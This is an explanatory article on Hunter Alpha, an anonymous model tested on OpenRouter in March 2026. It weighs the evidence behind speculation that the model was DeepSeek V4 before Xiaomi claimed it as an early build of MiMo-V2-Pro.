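# Hunter Alpha and the DeepSeek V4 speculation of March 2026

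## OpenRouter, anonymous model tests and the companies involved

Hunter Alpha was a large language model that appeared on March 11, 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers use many companies' AI models through one interface. The model was free, and its developer was anonymous. Many programmers thought it was a secret test of V4, the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On March 18, the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, as Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi*.

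A "stealth model" is a model that a company offers to the public under a code name without disclosing who made it. OpenRouter had carried at least a dozen of these since April 2025, so people guessing at Hunter Alpha's origin could compare it with earlier cases.

### How a request reaches a model

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) describes the company as the operator of a large language model aggregator, a service that gives customers access to other firms' models. A customer's program sends every request to the same web address with the same key. Each request contains the name of a model, such as "anthropic/claude-sonnet-4.6", and the messages for it to answer. OpenRouter's guide *How OpenRouter Model Routing Works* separates the choice of model from the choice of provider. A provider is a company that runs the model on its own computers, and may be the model's developer or a hosting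 firm. OpenRouter counts more than 400 models and 60 providers.

Customers normally choose the model and let OpenRouter choose the provider. Under the default rule in that guide, the platform first moves any provider with a serious outage in the last 30 seconds to the end of the list. It then picks at random among the cheapest of the rest, with weights proportional to 1/price². A provider that charges $1 per million tokens is therefore nine times as likely to get the request as one that charges $3. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes as a unit. OpenRouter has since changed the default and, according to its *Provider Routing* documentation, now compares providers on what a good response would really cost, speed, failure rates and the quality of their tool calls.

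With a stealth model there is presumably little choice of provider, since the anonymous company is likely to be the only one serving it. OpenRouter knows who the provider is, but the customer's program connects only to OpenRouter and receives the reply through it, so the customer never sees whose servers produced the reply.

### What a stealth listing hides and what it shows

Each model on OpenRouter has a public page, but a stealth model's page omits the developer's name. In March 2026, OpenRouter used its own name where the developer's would normally appear, before the slash in the model's identifier, as in "openrouter/hunter-alpha". By autumn 2026 it had replaced that prefix with "stealth/" on newer listings, and OpenRouter's *Stealth* (2026) explained that an outside company develops and operates such models. A listing can also contain invented details. OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model*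 (2025), which announced Cypher Alpha in July 2025, attributed the model to "Cypher Labs" and stated in the same sentence that this provider was fictional.

A stealth model's OpenRouter page still shows a good deal of information. Pony Alpha, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI later claimed, is a typical case. Its page gave a code name, a creation date of February 6, 2026, a context window (the most tokens a model can handle in one request) of 200,000 tokens, and one sentence praising its coding and roleplay. The page also shows whether a model is free, as stealth models usually are, and includes a chart of how many tokens users have sent through it.

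Some descriptions, including Hunter Alpha's, also give the number of parameters, which are the values in a model that training adjusts. Many large models use a design known as mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token. The parameters that run are called active. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 256 blocks in nearly every layer and uses eight of them per token, so only 15 billion of its 309 billion parameters are active. An engineer comparing models would want a listing to give both numbers, because the total determines how much memory a model needs, while the active share has more to do with its speed and running cost.

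Figures like these rule out fewer developers than one might expect. The stealth model Quasar Alpha already had a context window of a million tokens in April 2025. Willison noted on his programming blog, in *27 posts tagged “openrouter”*, that the Chinese company Moonshot had reached a trillion parameters with Kimi K2 in July 2025. He also points out that OpenRouter publishes statistics on which models its users favour. These statistics measure volume, which gives free models an advantage over paid ones.

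Beyond the page, users have the model's replies to go on, and four more terms describe what they can look for.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, the blogger davedean (2026) gives a made-up example in which one tokenizer has a single token for "elephant" and another builds the word from "ele", "p", "h" and "ant". Outsiders can notice such differences because OpenRouter reports how many tokens each request contains. Before Zhipu commented publicly, davedean used these differences to link Pony Alpha to the company.

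The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Some services show this reasoning to the user. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that comes before the user's message. The model's operator can use it to set the model's name or to have the model refuse questions about its maker.

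### Why a company would test this way

The simplest reason for testing a model anonymously is to collect data. OpenRouter told users in *“Stealth” model* (2025), which introduced Quasar Alpha, that it and the lab behind the model would log every prompt and reply to learn how people used the model and where it could improve. Everyday requests from thousands of programmers are harder for a lab to obtain than benchmarks, which it can buy or build.

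OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), dated September 14, later made the exchange a contract, giving users free access "in consideration for" their content. If the listing announces training, the provider receives and keeps prompts and replies in full. OpenRouter replaces the user's account with a hashed identifier, a code that stands in for it, and forbids the provider to trace the code back to the account. OpenRouter may withhold the provider's name at the provider's request, and users may not reverse engineer the models. The agreement came after Hunter Alpha. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to terms of service, dates the first reference to it in OpenRouter's general terms to July 7, 2026. But the listings had the main elements, free use and a notice about logging, from the start.

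Users give up privacy to use stealth models. The page for an earlier one, Andromeda Alpha, carried a request that users not upload personal or confidential information or use the model for business-critical systems.

The other reason is to keep a company's reputation from influencing feedback. Zhipu's technical report *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) says that removing the brand made the feedback on Pony Alpha "pure and unbiased" and let the model get past "geopolitical biases", presumably meaning foreign developers' reluctance to try or to credit a Chinese model. The argument has some merit, but the team's own figures count against the word "unbiased". In what the team called a preliminary statistic, 25% of users guessed that Pony Alpha was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 20% guessed DeepSeek, 10% guessed xAI's Grok, and the rest guessed GLM-5. So more than half had the wrong brand in mind, and a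 user who believes they are testing the next Claude is still judging the model with a brand in mind. The team did not say how many users it counted or how.

Anonymity also attracts users. Hugging Face's article *GLM-5* (2026) puts Pony Alpha's traffic at more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. An unknown brand would struggle to get that much traffic from an ordinary launch, even if the model were free.

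### Earlier stealth models and who turned out to have made them

Anonymous model testing began before OpenRouter adopted it. LMSYS is the research group behind Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. On April 30, 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a written LMSYS policy that allowed companies to have the public test unreleased models on the site with the names hidden.

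OpenRouter's first anonymous model test was Quasar Alpha, released on April 3, 2025. The company said it was the first time all its users could try a foundation model before its public release. A second code-named model, Optimus Alpha, followed within days. On April 14, *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) announced that both had been tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which went on sale that day at $2 per million input tokens. OpenRouter shut off the free versions immediately.

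Several more followed, and OpenRouter has added notes to many of the old listings. As of late 2026, OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) page links to a number of them:

| Code name | Later confirmed as | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha, Optimus Alpha | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI |
| Polaris Alpha | GPT-5.1, with minimal reasoning | OpenAI |
| Sherlock Think Alpha, Sherlock Dash Alpha | Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning | xAI |
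| Bert-Nebulon Alpha | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral |
| Andromeda Alpha | Nemotron Nano 2 VL | NVIDIA |
| Pony Alpha | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI |

The companies in the table are American, French and Chinese, and they range from the best-known laboratory in the field to a chipmaker. DeepSeek is not among them, so a stealth listing by itself gave no reason to favour it. The notes are incomplete, since OpenRouter's summaries of Horizon Beta, the two Sonoma models and Pony Alpha name no developer, although Zhipu has publicly claimed Pony Alpha.

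Pony Alpha is the closest precedent for Hunter Alpha. It appeared on OpenRouter on February 6, 2026, about a month before Hunter Alpha, and Zhipu confirmed five days later that it was part of GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. DeepSeek V4 was a popular guess then too. About a fifth of the guesses about Pony Alpha named DeepSeek, which suggests that people were ready to take any strong new model for V4. Quasar Alpha's confirmation had come eleven days after it appeared, so a user in March could reasonably expect a launch soon, but not know which company it would come from.

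### DeepSeek

Baptista (2026) explained in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, the first Reuters story on the episode, that DeepSeek's parent is a quantitative hedge fund, a firm that trades using mathematical models, while many of its rivals belong to technology conglomerates. DeepSeek became famous outside China through two cheap models, V3 and R1, the second of which is a reasoning model that works through a chain of thought before it answers. In January 2025, the two models set off a worldwide fall in technology shares because investors began to doubt that American companies needed to spend billions of dollars on computing power. People had that fall in mind as they watched for DeepSeek's next major version.

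V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek then released a series of updates, the last of which was V3.2 on December 1, 2025. When Hunter Alpha appeared, the company had not released a new model for three months.

DeepSeek also publishes its methods and its models' weights (the trained parameters), and competitors use both. Zhipu built GLM-5 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which saves computation on long texts by having the model attend only to the most relevant tokens. Xiaomi's engineers wrote that they trained MiMo-V2-Flash with a low-precision number format in a setup similar to DeepSeek-V3's. A model from another Chinese laboratory could therefore resemble DeepSeek's in its engineering even if DeepSeek had no part in making it.

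### Xiaomi's MiMo team and Luo Fuli

Few people would have suspected Xiaomi, which makes phones, household devices and, since 2024, electric cars, and came late to large models. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) reports in *小米MiMo两年逆袭，登顶全球调用量第一* ("Xiaomi's MiMo comes from behind in two years to lead the world in usage") that in 2023 Xiaomi's president Lu Weibing ruled out a general-purpose model like OpenAI's. At the time, the company's model team worked on the voice assistant in its phones and speakers. Xiaomi changed course once its cars were selling. According to DoNews, it put 7 billion yuan into AI research in 2024 and built a cluster of ten thousand graphics processors.

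Xiaomi released the first MiMo, a small model with 7 billion parameters, in April 2025. *MiMo* (Xia, Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained for reasoning. DoNews judges that it did well on mathematics and code but poorly at everyday tasks such as open conversation and long documents, and that Xiaomi was still well behind the leading Chinese developers.

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports results close to those of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most reasoning benchmarks, with about half as many parameters. Xiaomi trained the model on 27 trillion tokens and extended its context window from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens in the last stage of training. According to DoNews, it rose to sixth place in the world by weekly usage after its release. Anyone who followed such rankings in early 2026 had some reason to think Xiaomi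 could build a strong new model, though Hunter Alpha's advertised size of a trillion parameters was more than three times that of any model the MiMo team had released.

Luo Fuli, who heads the team, was a researcher at DeepSeek before joining Xiaomi. Luo is a core contributor to the MiMo-V2-Flash report and its corresponding author. Luo's move is one possible reason for a Xiaomi model to resemble a DeepSeek model, but it is hard to say how much it matters, since Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's methods from published work alone.

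## What was expected of DeepSeek V4 by early March 2026

People who took Hunter Alpha for DeepSeek V4 already expected V4 to have about a trillion parameters, a million-token context window, strong coding ability and the ability to work with images, and they thought it was overdue. DeepSeek had announced none of this. Most of it came from anonymous sources in the press, and some from web pages that cited no sources.

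### The January reports

The expectation of a February launch goes back to January 9, when The Information (2026) reported in *DeepSeek To Release Next Flagship AI Model With Strong Coding Ability* that two people with direct knowledge of DeepSeek's plans expected V4 in the "coming weeks". They also said that in early tests DeepSeek's employees had found V4 better at coding than existing Claude and GPT models. According to the Korean technology site Digital Today, The Information reported a target of the Lunar New Year in mid-February and warned that it could change.

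Reuters relayed the story the same day in *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* (Sharma, 2026), but said it could not immediately verify the report. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN, also citing The Information, added in *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026) that V4 had made breakthroughs in handling extremely long coding prompts.

V4's reputation for coding therefore started with one outlet and two anonymous people, who described DeepSeek's own tests of the model on internal benchmarks that outsiders could not check.

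A more precise claim soon circulated that V4 had scored 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in software projects. That would have put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%. *DeepSeek V4*, a blog post by the coding-assistant company Kilo Code, traced the number to a deleted Reddit post and a tweet. AI Insight Log's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* described the score as fabricated.

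### What others read into DeepSeek's papers and code

DeepSeek gave no release date but kept publishing research. In mid-January, *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026), a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, reported that analysts were looking to DeepSeek's recent papers for signs of the next model. Two papers attracted most of the attention.

The first, from December 31, introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. In most large models, each layer adds its result to a running signal that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections, an earlier idea, widen this signal into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. The mixing can amplify the signal from layer to layer until training becomes unstable. DeepSeek's method limits the mixing to prevent this. *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western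 AI Coding Dominance*, an article by the data-center hardware installer Introl, puts the amplification at 1.6 times with the limit and 3,000 times without it. Making the signal four times as wide added 6.7% to training time. Keeping large networks stable with so little extra training time would help a company planning a larger model.

The other paper, on a technique called Engram, came out in January. Engram gives a model a large table of stored information, indexed by short sequences of tokens, so the model spends less computation on reconstructing familiar facts and phrases. A gate suppresses anything from the table that does not fit the surrounding text. According to Introl, DeepSeek got the best results when it gave 20 to 25% of the model's capacity to the table. Scores on finding a detail in a long text rose from 84.2% to 97.0%, which seemed to fit The Information's report about long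 prompts.

Kilo Code listed Engram among the "technical truths" about V4 because DeepSeek had published the paper. But the paper showed only that DeepSeek had studied the technique. DeepSeek might still leave it out of V4, or not have it ready in time.

Programmers also found a hint in FlashMLA, software that DeepSeek publishes for running part of its models efficiently on graphics processors. On January 21, GMT8 Press' *DeepSeek's new model MODEL1 exposed* (2026) reported that an update contained 28 mentions of "MODEL1", which the code treated separately from V3.2. The two differed in how they laid out stored data in memory and handled low-precision numbers. By the end of the month, many people saw MODEL1 as the basis of V4, according to TrendForce's *ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek Reportedly Ready February Model Launches, Fueling China’s AI Race* (2026). The code is good evidence that DeepSeek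 was preparing a new architecture, but it did not reveal the model's name, size or release date.

### The trillion-parameter figure

The evidence for V4's size was weaker. TokenRing's *The DeepSeek Shock* (2026), an article from January 21, put V4 at a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active. It referred to V4's "announcement", although DeepSeek had not announced the model. Introl's article gave the same two numbers in nearly the same words. It also predicted a mid-February launch but described V4's weights as already available under an open license. One article may have copied the other, or both may have used the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence for the numbers.

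A better-sourced report appeared in the South China Morning Post before the Lunar New Year. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* relayed its account of an unnamed source, who described DeepSeek's next major model as a trillion-parameter system and said its growing size had delayed training. *DeepSeek is expected to only release a minor upgrade to V3*, from the financial news service Newsquawk, summarized the same report as saying that only a small update would come before the holiday. The trillion-parameter figure therefore came from one anonymous source, who contradicted The Information's source on the release date.

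That size would not have been unique to DeepSeek either. Besides Moonshot, Ant Group had reached a trillion parameters by mid-February with Ling-2.5-1T, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*.

### The missed holiday and the longer context window

Other Chinese companies were rushing to release models before DeepSeek did. On February 12, The Star's *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China's AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026) reported that the industry expected DeepSeek's next architecture during the holiday. ByteDance's Doubao 2.0, Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5 were all out by February 14, when Baptista listed the season's launches for Reuters. The Lunar New Year date then passed without V4. On February 20, during the holiday, Malay Mail (2026) carried a later version of the story, which still described V4 as coming "soon".

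On February 11, DeepSeek's app prompted some users to update to version 1.7.4. According to Deep News' *DeepSeek's New Model Approaches Release*, the update raised the chatbot's context window from 128,000 tokens to a million and moved its knowledge cutoff to May 2025. The previous cutoff was July 2024, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Expands Context Tenfold as Zhipu Rolls Out New Model* (2026). The new version still could not interpret images.

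AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service* reports the nearest thing to an official explanation, a message from a DeepSeek "official assistant" in a group for developers. The assistant wrote that the website and app were testing a new model structure for long texts, while the API, which other companies' programs connect to, remained on V3.2 with a 128,000-token context. AAStocks called this a "grey test", a Chinese term for trying a new version on some users before a full release.

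The million-token window was therefore the only major expectation with support from DeepSeek itself. Introl had given that figure for V4 before the predicted February launch, but without a traceable source. DeepSeek's assistant confirmed that the company had a working million-token system, but did not call it V4. The chatbot told Deep News that it was probably the last version of the V3 series. A chatbot's account of its own version is weak evidence, but this one fits the South China Morning Post's report of a minor upgrade before the holiday.

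### The Financial Times report and the chipmakers

The Financial Times reported a new release date on Friday, February 27. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model* relayed the report, in which two sources described V4 as a "multimodal" model that could generate text, pictures and video. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) put the release in the week of March 2 and added that DeepSeek had worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to make V4 run well on their latest hardware. None of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals*, V4 was to launch before China's annual parliamentary meetings opened on March 4.

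The Financial Times was the most authoritative source for the claim that V4 would be multimodal, but not the first. A leak about a smaller "V4 Lite" had already included the claim, and Kilo Code was discussing that leak in February. The claim also changed as people repeated it. "Multimodal" can mean that a model accepts images as input or that it produces them, and a model that does the first may not do the second. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) shows that V4-Pro, the larger version released in April, accepted only text.

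Reuters had reported on the chipmakers two days before the Financial Times. The Independent's *DeepSeek to release long-awaited AI model to challenge ChatGPT* (2026) summarized Reuters' finding that DeepSeek had shared V4 with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei but withheld it from American ones such as Nvidia. AI developers usually give chipmakers early access so that a new model runs well on their hardware. The newsletter article *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* describes the Chinese companies' access as performance testing. If Reuters' sources were right, some version of V4 was already running outside DeepSeek in February, which made a public test more believable than the papers or the code did.

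March 4 passed too. DeepSeek had now missed two release dates, although both came from anonymous sources and the company had committed to neither.

### V4 Lite

According to the February leak, V4 Lite's internal code name was "sealion-lite". BestHub's *What the DeepSeek V4 Lite Leak Reveals About Its Specs* repeated claims that the model could reason about images as well as text and performed better than DeepSeek's website and app. The evidence shown was a set of drawings in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code, including an Xbox controller in 54 lines and a pelican riding a bicycle in 42. Such drawings may show that a model is good at SVG, but they cannot establish which company made it or whether it can interpret a picture.

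The name supposedly appeared again on March 9, on DeepSeek's website, two days before Hunter Alpha. *DeepSeek V4 Status Report* (Evo, 2026), a post on a community site, attributed the sighting to "Chinese tech media" without naming an outlet. It also dated the Engram paper to January 2025, a year too early. *DeepSeek AI Latest Updates March 2026* (DeepSeek TechPulse, 2026), a blog that otherwise called V4 "imminent", marked the sighting as unconfirmed and noted that DeepSeek had not used the name.

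In a third version, AI Productivity's *DeepSeek Teases a Model Beyond V3.2 as V4 Anticipation Builds* says the expansion to a million tokens came on March 9 and that V4 Lite was the community's name for the result. But Reuters and others had reported that expansion in February, so some of the March excitement may have been about a month-old update under a new name. The available accounts give too little detail to rule out that DeepSeek changed its website again on March 9.

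### Why a quiet test seemed plausible

Reports had repeatedly predicted a launch that had not happened, so it was natural to suspect that DeepSeek had a nearly finished V4 and was still checking it. The February update had shown that the company would give users a new system before announcing it, but that update had not reached API customers, who were still using V3.2. An anonymous model on OpenRouter would have let DeepSeek test a long-context model with programmers, the users V4 was supposed to impress.

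Pony Alpha had also made the idea of stealth testing familiar. When Zhipu said in February that the model was its own, the World Internet Conference (2026) carried a report that treated such testing as a sign of Chinese developers' growing confidence. DeepSeek's rivals had launched their models over the holiday, so DeepSeek had a reason to want feedback before releasing its own.

The delays could also mean that V4 was not ready for public testing, since the South China Morning Post's source had blamed them on training. DeepSeek also had less need for OpenRouter because it could test new versions on its own popular app, as it had just done. The missed dates were consistent with either a model in final testing or one that was simply late. DeepSeek did not release a preview of V4 until April 24 (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*).

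The rumours also made a false match more likely, because anyone who had followed them would be looking for a trillion parameters and a million-token window. The May 2025 cutoff seemed more distinctive because it came from DeepSeek's working chatbot. Hunter Alpha gave the same month when Reuters tested it.

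## Hunter Alpha's listing on March 11 and the first guesses

Hunter Alpha's page on OpenRouter listed both of the numbers that people expected of V4. OpenRouter described it there as "a 1 Trillion parameter + 1M token context frontier intelligence model" for agentic use, meaning work in which a model carries out a long series of steps with software tools. The rest of the description was praise for its planning, reasoning and reliability, with a mention of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents. The exact context window was 1,048,576 tokens. The model accepted text and images, replied in text, and was free for both input and output. A copy of the page from March 13 has the same description, so both numbers were there before anyone had claimed the model.

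The page did not give the number of active parameters, a knowledge cutoff or benchmark scores. Users could check the context window by sending a very long prompt, but they had to trust the anonymous developer's parameter count because the model ran on someone else's servers. That count was the figure that most strongly suggested V4.

A notice below the description stated that the provider logged all prompts and completions (the model's replies) and might use them to improve the model. OpenRouter had put the same notice on the pages of earlier stealth models from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, so it didn't help identify the provider. The logging mattered more for privacy than it would have with an ordinary chatbot, because an agent working on a software project may send the model whole files from its user's computer.

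A second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, appeared the same day. OpenRouter's *Healer Alpha* (2026) calls it "omni-modal", with vision, hearing and reasoning, and lists a context window of 262,144 tokens. It was also free, and its description gave no parameter count. Many people correctly assumed that the two models came from one company. Healer Alpha was an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni.

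### Usage and early tests

On March 13, OpenRouter's page showed 65 billion prompt tokens and 4.02 billion completion tokens for Hunter Alpha, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Agents tend to produce such a ratio because they resend a task's history to the model at each step. Baptista reported that much of the traffic came from software development tools and agent frameworks such as OpenClaw, and that the total had passed 160 billion tokens by Sunday, March 15.

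Hunter Alpha averaged a little over 30 billion tokens a day over its first five days, which is a lot for a model with no known maker, but Pony Alpha had processed more than 40 billion on its first day. Both were free. The traffic shows that programmers were willing to try Hunter Alpha, but it is little evidence of whether the model was as good as people hoped V4 would be. Later accounts, such as AlgeriaTech's, give a much higher total of more than one trillion tokens.

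Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), an article published on March 18 before Xiaomi came forward, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who often posts informal tests of new models, ran some of the first tests of Hunter Alpha on March 12 and found it "only okay". One was the Lem Test. Another was to draw a unicorn using TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. Drawing the unicorn became a popular challenge after Microsoft researchers tried it on GPT-4 in 2023. These quick tests use a single prompt, but Hunter Alpha's developer advertised it for long tasks with many steps, so a middling result did not show that it was bad at its intended job.

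Intelligibberish also mentions testers who found Hunter Alpha weak at mathematics and more censored than earlier DeepSeek models. These reports were some evidence that DeepSeek had not made it, since a long-awaited flagship would probably not be worse at mathematics. But the article names none of the testers and gives no scores or example prompts. A developer can also easily change censorship between versions or tighten it with a system prompt, so a stricter model could still have come from DeepSeek.

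Other early users were more impressed. Geeky Gadgets' *DeepSeek V4 Stealth Models*, which draws on demonstrations by the channel Universe of AI, says that Hunter Alpha built working applications, including games, and that Healer Alpha produced professional-looking HTML dashboards. By 2026 many companies' models could do this kind of work, so the demonstrations did not help identify which company had made either model.

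### The case for DeepSeek

The DeepSeek theory was reasonable. Hunter Alpha had the size and context window that people expected of V4. It appeared a week after V4 missed its latest rumoured launch date, and two days after the unconfirmed sighting of "V4 Lite" on DeepSeek's website. When users asked Hunter Alpha about itself, some of its answers also seemed to fit DeepSeek.

DeepSeek also had a motive to release a model anonymously. Intelligibberish counted five missed release windows for V4 by mid-March, evidently including looser predictions as well as the two dates in the main press reports. It pointed out that a company can disown an anonymous model that performs badly. That would have appealed to DeepSeek because, after months of anticipation, a disappointing V4 would have been widely reported.

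Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds AI agent systems, told Baptista that the model stood out for combining a million-token context, reasoning ability and free access. "Most frontier models with that context window come with real cost at scale," Haouam said. Processing very long prompts takes a lot of computing power, so whoever was offering the model for free had money to spend or very efficient technology. DeepSeek was well funded and famous for cheap models.

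However, Haouam's remark describes why the model attracted attention, and Baptista does not quote Haouam as naming DeepSeek. The combination was not new among stealth models. Sonoma Sky Alpha and Sonoma Dusk Alpha had earlier offered context windows of two million tokens for free, and xAI's Sherlock Think Alpha was a reasoning model with a window of 1.8 million. Stealth models are usually free, so a price of zero does not indicate what the developer will charge later or what the model costs to run.

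Around March 14, the Chinese technology outlet Whale Lab reported that V4 would launch in April and also mentioned Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha. English-language sites picked up the report two days later. TechBriefly's *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent Hunyuan AI model set for April launch* (2026) said that the models' appearance on OpenRouter "suggests they could be early versions of DeepSeek V4". Dataconomy, also citing the report, said only that the two models had appeared and that nobody had claimed them. It is therefore unclear how much of the connection to V4 came from Whale Lab and how much TechBriefly added.

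Whale Lab was right about April, so it may have had good information about DeepSeek's schedule, though April was also the obvious next guess after the missed dates in February and March. Knowing the schedule would not have revealed who was behind an anonymous listing, and neither English summary mentions a source at DeepSeek or OpenRouter for the link. But a reader who saw the launch date and the two code names in one article could easily take them for a single piece of news.

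Some versions of the theory were circular. Geeky Gadgets wrote that Hunter Alpha's and Healer Alpha's "optimization for non-Nvidia hardware" could disrupt the chip market. OpenRouter's users cannot see what hardware a model runs on, and neither listing mentions chips. The claim comes from the reports that DeepSeek was working with Huawei and Cambricon on V4, so it applies to Hunter Alpha only if Hunter Alpha was V4. The same article says that files thought to contain V4's weights turned up around the same time, leading some people to suspect a deliberate leak, but it does not say who found the files or where.

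### How far the specifications narrowed the field

Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer who analysed the model, told Baptista that its scale and memory capacity matched the specifications that had circulated for V4 since early in the year. For those two numbers the match was exact, but the V4 rumours had included several other details:

| | V4, as rumoured | Hunter Alpha | Healer Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
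| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | Not given |
| Active parameters | About 32 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Output | Text, images and video | Text | Text |
| Main selling point | Coding | Long tasks by agents | Work with images, sound and video |

Hunter Alpha differed most clearly from the rumoured V4 in its output, since it accepted images but could not generate them. Healer Alpha made the pair look more like V4 because it accepted images, audio and video, but it also replied in text, and its context window was a quarter of the expected size. Combining Hunter Alpha's context window with Healer Alpha's range of inputs would still have left out the image generation expected of V4.

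This did not rule out DeepSeek. The rumours could be wrong, as the one about image and video generation turned out to be, and a company might test only part of a system. But if the rumours were unreliable, any match with them was also weaker evidence for DeepSeek.

The two numbers that did match were also less distinctive than they looked. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Ant Group already had trillion-parameter models, and Moonshot's latest, Kimi K2.5, had come out on January 27, 2026, six weeks before Hunter Alpha appeared. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a review of recent model designs, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka called Kimi K2.5 "A DeepSeek-Like Model at a 1-Trillion-Parameter Scale".

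Long context windows were also becoming more common. AINews' *a quiet day* (2026), a daily digest of AI discussion for March 10 and 11, includes a technical breakdown of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which handles 262,000 tokens natively and can be extended toward a million. The digest's main story was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a new open model with a million-token window and explicit support for agents. It has only 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active, so a window of that size did not require an enormous model.

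Fewer models had both a trillion parameters and a million-token window, and that combination favoured companies that could afford to train and serve a very large model. China alone had several, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Ant Group and Zhipu. The developer also didn't need to have released such a model before, since the point of a stealth test is to try something new. DeepSeek's own published models were well short of a trillion parameters too.

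### The case for Zhipu

The main rival theory was that Zhipu was testing a model on OpenRouter under a code name, as it had done with Pony Alpha a month earlier. No one had reported DeepSeek doing this. Intelligibberish suggested that Hunter Alpha could be the text model of an unreleased GLM-6, and Healer Alpha could be GLM-5V or some other multimodal model. Going from GLM-5's 744 billion parameters to a trillion would also be a smaller jump than going from DeepSeek's V3 to the rumoured V4.

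The timing weakened this guess, because Zhipu had launched GLM-5 in mid-February and would have had to work very quickly to have a successor ready for public testing by March 11. A multimodal addition to GLM-5 was more plausible, but it would explain only Healer Alpha.

Intelligibberish's most specific argument was that "the same anonymous OpenRouter provider account" had released Pony Alpha. This would have been close to proof if Zhipu had controlled that account, but the two models shared only the "openrouter/" prefix, which other companies' stealth models had also carried. On Hunter Alpha's page, OpenRouter lists them all under "More models from OpenRouter", along with its own tools, such as the Auto Router, which picks a model for each request. The prefix was therefore no more evidence for Zhipu than for OpenAI or xAI.

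Without that argument, the case for Zhipu rested on one recent precedent, though the precedent still showed that DeepSeek was not the only Chinese company with a reason to test this way. Intelligibberish suggested waiting to see whether Hunter Alpha disappeared before V4's launch and V4 then turned out to be similar, which it said would confirm the link to DeepSeek. This would have been a poor test, because stealth models normally disappear when their developers launch them, whoever the developers are, and two large Chinese models of the same generation were likely to have a good deal in common anyway.

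### How divided people were, and whether anyone named Xiaomi

Opinion was less settled than later accounts suggest. JadeGate's *The Mystery 1T Model Everyone Thought Was DeepSeek V4* claims that "within hours" the consensus on X, Reddit and Hacker News was "unanimous" for DeepSeek, but articles from before the reveal report disagreement. Intelligibberish described developers as split between DeepSeek and Zhipu, with some seeing signs of DeepSeek's reasoning methods and others seeing structural differences that pointed to a separate origin. Baptista's first story quoted Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI benchmark tests and had concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. He still found the speculation understandable, given the timing and the advertised capabilities.

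Those articles were published a week after the listing, so opinion could have been more uniform on the first day. But there is little evidence that the listing drew wide attention at first. AINews checked 544 Twitter accounts and 12 subreddits for its digest of March 10 and 11, and its list of the most popular tweets doesn't include Hunter Alpha, although the digest may have been finished before the news spread. AlgeriaTech's description of DeepSeek as the "leading" guess is closer to the contemporary reports than JadeGate's "unanimous".

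AlgeriaTech also writes that "Nobody guessed Xiaomi." None of the articles that TechBriefly, Geeky Gadgets, Intelligibberish and Baptista published before the announcement names the company as a candidate, though Intelligibberish allowed that the models might come from "somewhere else entirely". AlgeriaTech's claim is hard to prove, because someone may well have suggested Xiaomi in a chat channel or forum thread that no journalist picked up, but the guess had no visible support.

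Little in the listings suggested Xiaomi. Healer Alpha's context window was the same size as that of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, but also the same size as Qwen3.5's. Hunter Alpha was far larger than Xiaomi's earlier models, and its context window was about four times as long as MiMo-V2-Flash's.

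## What the chatbot said about itself, and how much that could show

Reuters questioned Hunter Alpha before Xiaomi came forward. It published the answers on March 18. Baptista reported that the model described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data. DeepSeek's own chatbot gave the same month. When Reuters asked who had created it, the model replied, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length."

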